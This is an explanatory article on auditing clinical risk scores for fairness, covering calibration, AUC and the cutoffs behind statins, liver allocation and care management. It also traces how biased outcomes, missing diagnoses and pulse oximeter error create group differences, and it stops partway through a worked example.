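# Fairness in clinical risk prediction: auditing the score or the decision

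## What a clinical risk score is and how it puts patients in order

A clinical risk score is a number that estimates how likely a patient is to have a specified event, such as a heart attack, an emergency admission or death, within a set time. Hospitals, insurers and national health services use these scores to decide who gets a donated organ, a preventive drug or a call from a nurse, and who gets it first. A doctor can calculate some scores from a few blood tests, while others come from models run every month on most of a country's medical records. Most scores are probabilities, written as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage, though a few use a scale of points.

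A score that works less well for one group of patients than for another can send care to the wrong people, so researchers have begun to compare how scores perform for women and men, poor and rich districts, and different ethnic groups. They disagree on what to check. Some examine the score itself across its whole range, while others examine which patients fall above or below a cutoff. The choice matters because a score can closely match real risks in every group and still lead to very different error rates once doctors act on a fixed cutoff, as Scotland's national score for emergency admissions does.

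### From past records to a number

To make a score, researchers need old records, an event to predict, and a statistical model that connects the two. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026) used records of Ontario hospital admissions from 2004 to 2022 to predict which older patients would remain in hospital after they no longer needed acute care, often because they lacked a place in long-term care or support at home. After exclusions, the data contained about nine million observations on 1.3 million people aged 65 or over.

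The recorded outcome is the event that a model learns to predict, usually written Y, with Y = 1 for patients who had the event and Y = 0 for those who did not. In Ontario, Y = 1 meant that a physician, discharge planner or other member of the care team had formally designated the patient as delayed within 90 days. The outcome was therefore a human judgement entered as a code. Recorded outcomes are often like this, and they can differ from need, meaning how much a patient stands to gain from care, which is what a health system wants to know.

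Next come the inputs, written X. The Ontario team used age, sex, income, region, existing illnesses, falls, mobility, home care and more, with a clinical history reaching back two years. They then fitted two kinds of model. Logistic regression, the traditional choice in medicine, gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

R = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

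Here R is the score, x₁, x₂ and so on are the patient's characteristics, and fitting the model means finding the weights b that make the scores best match past patients' outcomes. The other model, extreme gradient boosting, adds together many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. It did better than logistic regression here.

The team set aside a tenth of the patients for testing and reported the model's accuracy on them, so none of their records were used to fit the model. They also rescaled the model's raw outputs to agree better with observed rates. This mattered because they had trained the model on a balanced sample, a common approach when the outcome is rare. A model trained on data in which delays are more common than in practice will tend to overestimate everyone's risk.

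To score a new patient, someone enters the characteristics X, and the model returns R. R is meant to estimate the true risk, which *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) denotes ρ = P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the outcome among patients with those inputs. The term "true risk" may mislead a newcomer, because ρ depends only on the recorded inputs. Two patients with the same recorded age, illnesses and address have the same ρ, even if one of them has a daughter next door who can help and will certainly go home on time. A model with more inputs would estimate a different ρ.

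The estimated risk also depends on the population whose records were used to build the score. SCORE2, a European score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, divides the continent into four regions by average risk and tailors its estimates to each (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*).

### Why health systems use the number itself

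Many hospitals keep the numerical score instead of reducing it to a label, "high risk" or "not high risk", and the most obvious reason is scarcity. In the United States, 24,376 adults were on the waiting list for a liver at some time in 2024, and surgeons carried out 10,886 adult transplants, according to Kwong, Lake and colleagues in the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, the yearly statistics of the national transplant system. Of the 15,246 adults who left the list that year, about one in eight left because they had died or had become too sick for the operation. A label would be of little use in deciding who should have the next liver, because practically everyone on the list needs one.

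Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, point out that people often use risk scores to decide how much help to give, or how soon, whereas most research on fairness had assumed a yes-or-no decision. For example, a clinic might text a patient at 10% risk, phone one at 30% and send a pharmacist to one at 60%. Ghazalbash and colleagues chose their fairness measures on these grounds, since in their view hospitals use risk scores mainly to rank patients.

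The cutoff also depends on capacity, which changes. A team that telephoned everyone with a risk above 35% last week may reach only those above 50% this week if two nurses are off sick. Petersen and colleagues give medical triage as an example of a setting where nobody knows beforehand how many resources will be available, so any fairness requirement would have to hold wherever the cutoff falls.

Clinicians can also weigh the probability against everything else they know. A doctor who sees 12% on one chart and 48% on another can consider each figure alongside the patient's wishes and the side effects of treatment. If both charts say only "below threshold", the doctor can't see that the risks differ. Petersen and colleagues count this among the main attractions of risk scores, because the probability shows how uncertain the outcome is and so leaves room for human judgment.

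### Four patterns of use

In the United States, a score sets the order of the waiting list for liver transplants. Candidates aged 12 and over have a MELD (model for end-stage liver disease) score, which runs from 6 to 40 and reflects the risk of dying on the waiting list within 90 days. It combines blood tests such as creatinine, bilirubin, sodium and a measure of clotting, and since July 2023 it has also included albumin and sex, because earlier versions understated women's risk. Cafarella (2022) explains in *Improving Liver Allocation*, a briefing paper for the transplant network's board, that the list is based on medical urgency, so the candidates most likely to die come first.

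Blood type, waiting time and distance from the donor's hospital also affect a candidate's place in the queue. A small group with sudden liver failure or a similar emergency goes ahead of everyone with an ordinary score, and some other candidates get extra points for conditions whose urgency the blood tests miss. Kwong and colleagues report that 19.2% of adult recipients in 2024 had a laboratory score of 14 or lower, which suggests that livers don't go strictly to the candidates with the highest laboratory scores. The score still largely determines the order, but there is no cut-off, so whether a score of 28 is enough to receive a liver depends on who else is waiting and where the next donor's hospital is.

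In care management, teams of nurses, pharmacists and community health workers contact patients who seem likely to be hospitalised, working down a list until they run out of time. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, followed such a programme in Washington State among adults on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Every month the staff received a ranked list and were told to prioritise the top 30%. That threshold was based on the size of the teams and had no clinical meaning.

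The study is also a useful reminder that risk and need can come apart. At one set of clinics the teams went on ranking patients by their predicted risk of an emergency visit or a hospital stay. At another set they switched to ranking the same high-risk patients by how much care management would probably lower that risk. The authors' example of the difference is a comatose patient on a ventilator, whose predicted costs are enormous and for whom a community health worker can do nearly nothing. Someone who has just started insulin may have a lower risk and far more to gain. Clinics that ranked by expected benefit had 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 member-months than the clinics that ranked by risk. I would be a poor guide to the effect's true size, and so would anyone relying on this study alone: 

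nobody assigned the clinics at random, and several of the authors work for Waymark, the company that runs the service.

Scotland's SPARRA score ("Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission") runs from 1 to 99 and estimates a patient's percentage chance of an emergency hospital admission in the coming year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for around 80% of the population and sends it to general practitioners, who decide how to use it. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, describe its purpose as helping general practitioners to plan care before a crisis. No rule obliges them to act at any particular score, but they once had an incentive to review patients with scores from 40 to 60, which was meant to find people not yet known to be at high risk. This range had an upper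 cut-off as well as a lower one, so the incentive did not cover a patient with a score of 75.

Prescribing statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol, comes closest to using a single fixed threshold. In *Quality statements* (2025), NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England, sets the standard that doctors prescribe a high-intensity statin, or another drug where a statin is unsuitable, to adults whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 10% or more. American guidance uses bands. According to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), doctors can consider treatment at a ten-year risk of 3% to under 5%, and should consider it, after talking with the patient, at 5% to under 10%. Thresholds also change. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, estimate that the latest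 American revision raised the share of adults aged 30 to 79 who are eligible for statins from 39.8% to 54.3%.

### The basic measures

Suppose a clinic has ten patients with scores for emergency admission, and a year later it looks up what happened to them.

| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

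The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, P(Y = 1 | G = g), where G is the patient's group. Four of these ten patients were admitted to hospital, so the base rate is 40%. It does not depend on the score.

Calibration concerns whether the number means what it appears to mean. A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, patients with a score of r have the outcome at rate r:

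P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every r and every g

Ten patients with ten different scores are too few to check this, so suppose that 50 women and 50 men all have a score of 0.2. If 10 women and 10 men go into hospital, the score is calibrated at 0.2 in both groups. If 5 women and 15 men do, the total is still 20 in 100, so a check on all patients together would find nothing wrong. But the score is twice the women's actual rate and a third lower than the men's, which is why calibration has to be checked within each group. In real data few patients share exactly the same score, so researchers usually compare patients whose scores are close together.

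Ranking accuracy is a separate matter. Its usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve", and the easiest way to understand it is as a contest between pairs. Pick one patient at random from those who had the outcome and one from those who did not. The AUC is the chance that the patient with the outcome has the higher score:

AUC = P(R₁ > R₀)

where R₁ is the score of the patient with the outcome and R₀ that of the patient without it. In the table there are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The admitted patient at 0.9 outscores all six patients who stayed at home, those at 0.7 and 0.6 outscore five each, and the one at 0.3 outscores three. That makes 19 pairs out of 24, an AUC of 0.79. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking 1. The Ontario model reached 0.82 on the patients its makers had kept back.

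A score can rank patients correctly but give inaccurate probabilities, or the reverse. Halving every number in the table leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.79, but the probabilities are now badly wrong. Petersen and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a model assigns every patient the base rate of their group. This model is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank patients within a group. A transplant queue depends on the order, whereas a patient deciding whether to take a drug for the next thirty years needs an accurate probability.

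The two remaining measures need a cut-off, t. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome who score at or above t, P(R ≥ t | Y = 1). The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome who score at or above t, P(R ≥ t | Y = 0). With a cut-off of 0.5, the clinic in the table would pick out three of the four patients who later went into hospital, so its sensitivity would be 75%. It would also pick out two of the six who did not, a false positive rate of 33%. If it raised the cut-off to 0.65, sensitivity would fall to 50% and the false positive rate to 17%. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off.

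Papers on this subject do not always count false positives in the same way. At a cut-off of 0.5, the clinic picks out five patients, two of whom never needed a bed. This could fairly be called an error rate of two in five, and it is known as the false discovery rate. The false positive rate divides the same two patients by all the patients who never needed a bed, including those below the cut-off.

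### Auditing the score and auditing the decision

A score-level audit compares groups on the continuous score, without choosing a cut-off, using measures such as calibration within groups and the AUC. A threshold-level audit compares groups on the yes-or-no decisions that a stated cut-off produces, using sensitivity, the false positive rate or another measure of right and wrong decisions. The ten patients above have one AUC but a different pair of error rates at nearly every cut-off, so the result of a threshold-level audit can be different at 0.5 than at 0.65.

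The two audits gave very different results for the Scottish score. Thoma and colleagues compared the score across age, sex, deprivation, ethnicity and place of residence, and found it well calibrated across the groups. They then calculated the error rates that would result if doctors acted on everyone above a cut-off, trying cut-offs from 1 to 99. These rates varied widely between groups. A health board would therefore have been reassured or worried about the same score, depending on whether it checked only calibration or only error rates.

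Petersen and colleagues would audit the score first. They argue that any measure that depends on a cut-off makes an assumption about how bad it is to miss a patient compared with treating one needlessly, and whoever builds the model may not know the answer. Sometimes there is no formal decision to audit, as when a doctor glances at a SPARRA score and thinks it over. Thoma and colleagues give a reason to look beyond the score, because even one that predicts very accurately in every group may have different consequences for different groups once practitioners act on it.

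There are three positions on this choice. Petersen and colleagues hold that a score should be equally accurate for every group, meaning about as well calibrated in each and about as good at separating patients who will have the outcome from those who will not. A second position, which draws on Kallus and Zhou, is that equal need should mean equal rank, so a patient who will have the outcome should have the same chance of ranking above one who will not, whichever groups the two come from. The third is that fairness belongs to the decision. People who hold this view compare how a stated cut-off affects each group, and may ask for equal sensitivity ("equality of opportunity" in Chakradeo and colleagues' glossary) or for both equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates ("equalized odds").

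## How differences between groups get into a risk score

Suppose a health board finds that its average risk score is lower in one part of a city than in another. People in the lower-scoring area may be healthier. Or they may be just as ill but see a doctor less often, so fewer of their illnesses are on file. Or they may have had better treatment for years. The average score could be the same in all these cases, but the right response would differ. An audit of either the score or the decision will turn up differences like this one, so it helps to know how they arise. They can arise in at least seven ways, and several can affect the same score at once.

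### Real differences in risk

An outcome can be more common in some groups because more of their members are old, ill or exposed to something harmful. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use the term "covariate shift" for the simplest version, in which the same inputs carry the same risk in every group but some groups have more people with high-risk inputs. For example, a 70-year-old smoker may have the same risk in either half of a city, but one half has more 70-year-old smokers. A score that includes age and smoking will correctly give that half a higher average.

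If a score leaves out an input that accounts for a difference in risk between groups, it will be poorly calibrated for those groups. Intensive care units often use the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which adds up points for failing organs and ignores age. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025) compared it with a version that adds age. In the first set of patients, observed mortality was 25.9% among White patients on life support and 20.5% among Black patients. SOFA alone predicted 22.9% for White patients and 23.6% for Black patients, reversing the observed order. Adding age changed the predictions to 24.6% for White patients and 22.7% for Black patients, presumably because the White patients were older. The new version still overestimated Black patients' mortality by about two percentage points, so age explains only part of the error.

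Real differences also affect who reaches the top of the list, even when the score is perfect. Petersen and colleagues imagine two groups of equal size, with base rates of two-thirds and one-third, and a model that returns everyone's true risk. The model is calibrated in both groups and has the same AUC in each. The higher-risk group contains two-thirds of the patients who will have the outcome, but it makes up only half of the patients selected when the cut-off is low enough to include everyone, and well over two-thirds when the cut-off is high.

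Ranking accuracy can also differ between groups when the model has no mistakes. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will generally perform differently in groups whose risks are distributed differently. For example, age helps a lot in ranking residents by risk in a district where people are anywhere from 40 to 90, but hardly at all in a retirement village where nearly everyone is between 70 and 75. A lower AUC in the village might only mean that its residents are similar to one another.

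### A recorded outcome that stands in badly for need

The best-known example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for care management, the same kind of extra support that the Medicaid teams in Washington State offered. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. The tools are usually proprietary, but these researchers had the inputs, the scores, the outcome the model predicted and data on the patients' later health. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

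The model used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital converted these predictions to percentiles and automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme. For those above the 55th, it sent their primary care doctor background information and asked whether the programme would help them.

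Predicting cost was a defensible choice. Saving money was one of the programme's aims, sicker patients cost more on average, and the Society of Actuaries also evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

Yet Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had worse-controlled diabetes and hypertension, more severe kidney failure and more anaemia. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%.

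However, the score was well calibrated in both groups for cost, its recorded outcome. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was badly calibrated for health because the link between health and cost differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. They had less surgery and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

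Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare kept some patients from getting care, and that distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases also contributed. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicted spending accurately was bound to understate how ill Black patients were.

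The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data. They used the same inputs and method for all three and changed only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
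| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the score from predicting cost to predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The new group accounted for somewhat less of the hospital's spending, which matters only to the extent that the programme is meant to reduce spending.

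Doctors' judgement did little to make up for the choice of outcome. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked people at random within each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference is well within the range of chance. Enrolling those with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some improvement on a measure of health was to be expected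 because the index was partly a prediction of health, and the test used stored data, before any hospital had used the new version. Still, the result shows that using a different recorded outcome could remove most of the gap without adding race to the model.

### Disease that nobody recorded

A diagnosis gets into a patient's record only if the patient sees a clinician who orders the right test and records the result. In their review *What is Fair?*, Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024) report that patients on low incomes have more measurements missing from their records, partly because they have less access to care. This can happen even among insured patients, such as those at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Black patients there averaged more emergency visits a year than White patients (0.35 against 0.19) but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 against 4.94). Doctors tend to notice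 high blood pressure or early diabetes at routine appointments. The study's count of chronic conditions depends on such diagnoses, so the real gap in health may have been wider than reported.

The effect of incomplete records on a score depends on which part is incomplete. For example, two districts might each have diabetes in 20% of adults. In the first, doctors find 90% of the cases, so the records show a rate of 18%. In the second, they find 60%, so the records show 12%. A model trained to predict recorded diabetes will give people in the second district lower scores. It will also appear perfectly calibrated, because the auditor checks its predictions against the same incomplete records.

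If the missing diagnosis is an input and the outcome is nearly always recorded, as death is, checking calibration within each group will reveal the problem. The model gives a man with undiagnosed heart failure the same score as an otherwise similar man with a healthy heart. In a group with many such men, more people will die than the score predicts.

Intensive care data offer a rough parallel. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026) tested a revised version of SOFA and found it about equally well calibrated in every recorded racial or ethnic group. Neither race nor ethnicity was recorded for another 14.3% of patients. Of these, 14.1% died in intensive care, compared with 7.2% of patients overall, and their odds of death were roughly 1.9 times what the score implied. A missing race entry is not a missed diagnosis, and some of these patients may have arrived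 too ill to answer questions. But the score underestimated risk most for the patients with incomplete records, and an audit that excluded them for lack of a group label would have missed this.

### An input that is less accurate in some groups

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger. It estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen, from how much of each colour the tissue absorbs. Skin pigment also affects the light. To find out how much this changes the reading, researchers compare it with a sample of arterial blood taken at the same moment.

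Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five oximeters on 903 ventilated patients in 24 English intensive care units. The National Health Service had given these devices to people with covid-19 to use at home. The researchers measured skin tone with an optical instrument instead of relying on ethnicity. On average, oxygen readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin.

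That small difference had a large effect at the cut-offs people used. The home scheme told patients to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or lower. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the device still read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements for lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for darker skin, depending on the model. False alarms were less common for darker skin, as expected when a device reads too high.

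American hospital records show a similar pattern. Jang and Suh's *PULSE OXIMETRY MEASUREMENT ERROR, OCCULT HYPOXEMIA, AND ORGAN DYSFUNCTION* (2026) found that, in 45,519 admissions to intensive care, oximeters overstated saturation by 1.13 points in White patients and 1.76 in Black patients. Occult hypoxaemia, which is dangerously low oxygen behind an acceptable reading, occurred in 2.4% of the White patients and 3.6% of the Black patients. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (2021) found that a White patient with a reading of 94% had a 5% risk of hidden low oxygen, while a Black patient had the same risk at 97%.

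*Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* (2024), however, examined 579 patients at one American centre and found no clinically significant link between the error and skin colour, graded on a visual scale. It also found that skin colour varied widely within each racial category. The English study is stronger evidence here because it was larger, measured skin tone with an instrument and deliberately recruited many people with darker skin. Still, the error in that study varied at least fivefold between devices, which suggests that a hospital can't assume its own oximeters have the average error.

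The error then passes into any score that uses the reading. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, NEWS2, to spot patients who are getting worse. According to the scoring table in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*, a saturation of 96% or more scores no points on the standard scale, 94–95% scores one, 92–93% scores two, and anything lower scores three. A patient whose true saturation is 93% but who reads 95% therefore gets one point instead of two. NEWS2 also gives two points to anyone on supplementary oxygen. If the staff see 95% and decide that the patient doesn't need oxygen, the patient doesn't get those two points either. *A requirement for the use of supplementary oxygen* (2024) raises the same concern about rules that make treatment depend on whether a patient is already receiving oxygen.

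SOFA has a similar weakness in how it grades the lungs. It compares the oxygen in arterial blood with the oxygen the patient breathes in, but clinicians may substitute an oximeter reading when there is no blood sample. *PaO2/FiO2 and SpO2/FiO2 ratios revisited* (2026) warns that the substitute ratio can be too high in darker-skinned patients, which makes their lungs look healthier than they are.

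*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) found that, among 95,549 intensive care patients, Black patients died less often than White patients with the same SOFA score. If the problem described above were the only one with SOFA, they would have died more often. Overestimating Black patients' risk of death put them at a disadvantage under emergency plans that ration scarce equipment, because those plans give lower priority to people who seem likely to die. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (2021) found that SOFA and two other scores overestimated mortality in every group, and did so most for African American and Hispanic patients.

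So some other error must outweigh the oximeter's. The missing age term is one candidate, although it accounted for less than a third of the overestimate in the study of life support. Calibration shows only the combined effect of the errors in a score. A hospital that bought better oximeters and changed nothing else might make SOFA's calibration worse for Black patients, since accurate readings would raise scores that are already too high.

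The effect of the faulty readings on treatment is less clear. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* (2022) suggests that falsely reassuring readings may have influenced decisions to admit covid-19 patients or step up their care. Zhang, Jung and Mahajan (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, used causal methods to isolate the effect on the decision whether to put a patient on a ventilator, and found it minimal. Doctors making that decision usually have plenty of other evidence. An early warning score on a general ward, where staff take blood samples less often, may depend more on the pulse oximeter.

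### Inputs that predict less well in some groups

A developer who knows that an instrument reads two points too high can subtract two points, but random error is harder to remove. Jang and Suh found that oximeter errors were more scattered in Black patients, with a standard deviation of 4.43 points against 3.81 in White patients. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (2022) found both a larger average error and worse precision among Black patients in American veterans' hospitals. Even after a correction for the average error, the same reading would be weaker evidence about a Black patient's oxygen than about a White patient's. Correcting the average is not simple either, because *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found that the gap between groups grew as the readings fell.

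The weaker the evidence about a patient, the closer the best risk estimate is to the group's base rate. If a doctor knew only which group a patient belonged to, the best estimate would be the base rate. In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 will have the outcome. An input to the score, such as a blood test, is high for 250 patients in each group and low for the other 750.

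| | High result: outcome rate | Low result: outcome rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% (125 of 250) | 10% (75 of 750) | 0.73 |
| Group B | 30% (75 of 250) | 16.7% (125 of 750) | 0.58 |

A model given each patient's group will use these rates as its scores. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody in group B scores above 30%. With a cut-off of 40%, the hospital would select 250 patients from group A and none from group B, even though the same number of patients in each group will have the outcome. A calibration check would find no problem, but the AUCs of the two groups would clearly differ.

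Now suppose the model can't tell the groups apart. It will give everyone with a high result the pooled rate of 40%, and everyone with a low result 13.3%. Equal numbers from each group now reach the cut-off, but the scores are no longer calibrated within each group. Among people with a high result, 40% overstates the risk for those in group B and understates it for those in group A. Group B's scores, which used to bunch in the middle, are now spread too widely.

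Real differences in ranking accuracy between groups vary a good deal in size. In the 2021 comparison of SOFA across ethnicities, three groups in one American database had AUCs between 0.767 and 0.787. Asian patients had a considerably lower AUC in that database, but not in a second one. In the 2026 test of SOFA-2, AUCs ranged from 0.74 for Asian patients to 0.79 for Black patients, with no statistically significant difference from White patients. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger AUC gap of 0.262 between subgroups in about 99,000 records of American hospital patients with diabetes. Other types of model had the same problem, which suggests that the cause lay in the data. The inputs might be weak, but a narrower range of real risk in one subgroup, as in the retirement village, would also lower the AUC.

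### Too few patients to learn from

Developers usually fit a model to all the patients in the records at once, so a small group has little effect on the result. In the invented blood test example, if the model cannot tell the groups apart and group A is nine times the size of group B, the pooled rate for patients with a high result rises from 40% to 48%, because nearly all of them come from group A. The true rate in group B is still 30%. The smaller a group is, the closer its scores come to the majority's rates, even if its own rates are different.

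Building a separate model for the small group avoids that problem, but the model's estimates are less precise because it is fitted to fewer patients. If 30% of patients with a high result have the outcome, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.9 percentage points with 2,500 such patients and about 9 points with 25. An estimate of 20% or 40% from the smaller sample would not be surprising. The model also fits chance patterns in the data, so its calibration is erratic, with predicted risks too high in one part of the range and too low in another, and it ranks patients less accurately.

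Genetics is the standard clinical example of data being scarce for some groups. Gao and colleagues note that most data for genetic studies come from people of European ancestry, and that polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants, are often less accurate for everyone else. Scarce data can also make poor accuracy hard to detect. Gao and colleagues report that public collections of images for testing skin-disease models contain no biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin, so a developer who relied on them could not measure how well a model finds those cancers.

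A model learns about risk from patients who have the outcome as well as from those who don't, so the total number of patients in a group can be misleading. Martin and colleagues weighted their recruitment towards darker skin, and about half of their 903 patients were in the two darkest categories. But only 95 of the 5,656 blood samples showed a saturation below 88%. Patients in the darkest category made up a sixth of the total, so if the low samples were evenly spread, about 16 would have come from that category. An ordinary hospital dataset of the same size, collected without deliberately including these patients, could easily contain only two or three low samples from them.

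### Treatment that has already worked

Medical records show what happened to patients under the care they received. If more people in one group received effective care, that group's recorded risk will be lower than its risk without that care. Suppose two groups would each have a 20% risk of a heart attack without treatment, and a drug halves that risk, which is more than most preventive drugs achieve. If 20% of the first group and 80% of the second take the drug, their recorded heart attack rates will be 18% and 12%.

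A model trained on these records will be well calibrated as long as the rate of drug use in each group stays the same. It will also rank the second group as lower risk, which is fine for predicting how many hospital beds the two groups will need but misleading for deciding who should have the drug. If a clinic took the 12% as a sign that the second group had little need for the drug and withdrew it, the group's risk would return to 20%.

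When a hospital uses a risk score to allocate help, the score can lead later records to understate risk. Patients with high scores get extra care, some avoid the outcome as a result, and similar patients then look safer in the data. Obermeyer and colleagues had to consider this because the care-management programme might have improved the health measures they used to check the score. They ran several tests to rule out a large effect. Only 1.3% of their observations came from enrolled patients, so the programme was unlikely to have changed the overall results much, although its influence could have been greater among the highest scores. The better a programme works and the more people it reaches, the less a developer can rely on later data to show untreated risk.

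### Telling real risk from error

The recorded rates of 18% and 12% appeared in two earlier examples, one where doctors missed cases of diabetes and one where a drug prevented heart attacks. They could also be the true rates in two untreated groups with complete records. If the inputs and recorded outcomes were the same in all three situations, the model, its calibration and its AUC would be the same too. For the group at 12%, though, the sensible response would be more testing if diagnoses were missed and continued treatment if the drug was preventing heart attacks. A hospital could take the lower score at face value only if the rates were true and treatment had not lowered them.

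Nobody can separate real differences between groups from errors by studying the score alone. Pfohl and colleagues point out that some kinds of bias in collecting and measuring data leave no sign in the data themselves, so an analyst needs to know how the bias arose. In a 2020 comment, Kusner and Loftus argue more generally that many causal explanations can fit the same dataset, so researchers need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the comment in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader.

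Group differences in a score are easier to interpret when the outcome is recorded accurately for everyone. Deaths in intensive care revealed SOFA's errors for Black patients, and arterial blood measurements revealed the oximeter's. When the outcome is accurate, poor calibration in one group is good evidence of a mistake in the inputs or the fitting, although it doesn't identify which. If the difference in average score between groups matches the difference in their outcomes, it probably reflects a real difference in risk under current care. A lower AUC in one group is still ambiguous, because the inputs may be poor or the group's members may face similar risks.

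A difference in risk can be real without being natural or just. Pfohl and colleagues attribute part of the difference in health between racial and ethnic groups to the conditions in which people live. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, HbA1c, which measures average blood sugar over the preceding months, was 6.4% in Black patients and 5.9% in White patients. A score that ranked Black patients higher for diabetes complications on that basis would reflect a real danger, whatever had caused it. The researchers could establish this only because they had laboratory results to compare with the scores. With the scores and the bills alone, they would have found that the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

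## Why the measures of fairness conflict: a worked example

Suppose a health board has complete records, instruments that work equally well for everyone, and a score for emergency admission that gives each patient's true risk. An auditor comparing two groups of patients could still find that they fare equally or very unequally, depending on the measure. For example, Petersen and colleagues imagine two groups with base rates of two-thirds and one-third. If the risks in each group follow a simple pattern, a reader can work out the measures by hand.

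### Two groups and a perfect score

Each group has 3,000 patients. High risks are common in group A and rare in group B. To be exact, the true risk r runs from 0 to 1 with these densities:

Group A: 2r

Group B: 2(1 − r)

A density is a curve whose height shows how common each risk is, and the area under it between two risks is the share of patients in that range. Both densities here are straight lines. The share of patients with a risk of t or more is 1 − t² in group A and (1 − t)² in group B. Three-quarters of group A and one-quarter of group B therefore have a risk of at least 0.5.

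A group's base rate is its average true risk. With the integrals running from 0 to 1, that gives:

Group A: ∫ r × 2r dr = 2/3

Group B: ∫ r × 2(1 − r) dr = 1/3

So 2,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B will go into hospital. Call them cases, and the others non-cases.

The score is calibrated in both groups because it equals the true risk. For example, 70% of patients with a score of 0.7 are cases in each group.

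The AUC is harder to calculate because it depends on the distributions of scores among cases and non-cases. Among patients with risk r, a proportion r are cases. The density of scores among a group's cases is therefore the group's overall density multiplied by r and divided by its base rate. For non-cases, the overall density is multiplied by 1 − r and divided by one minus the base rate.

| | Cases | Non-cases |
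|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3r² | 6r(1 − r) |
| Group B | 6r(1 − r) | 3(1 − r)² |

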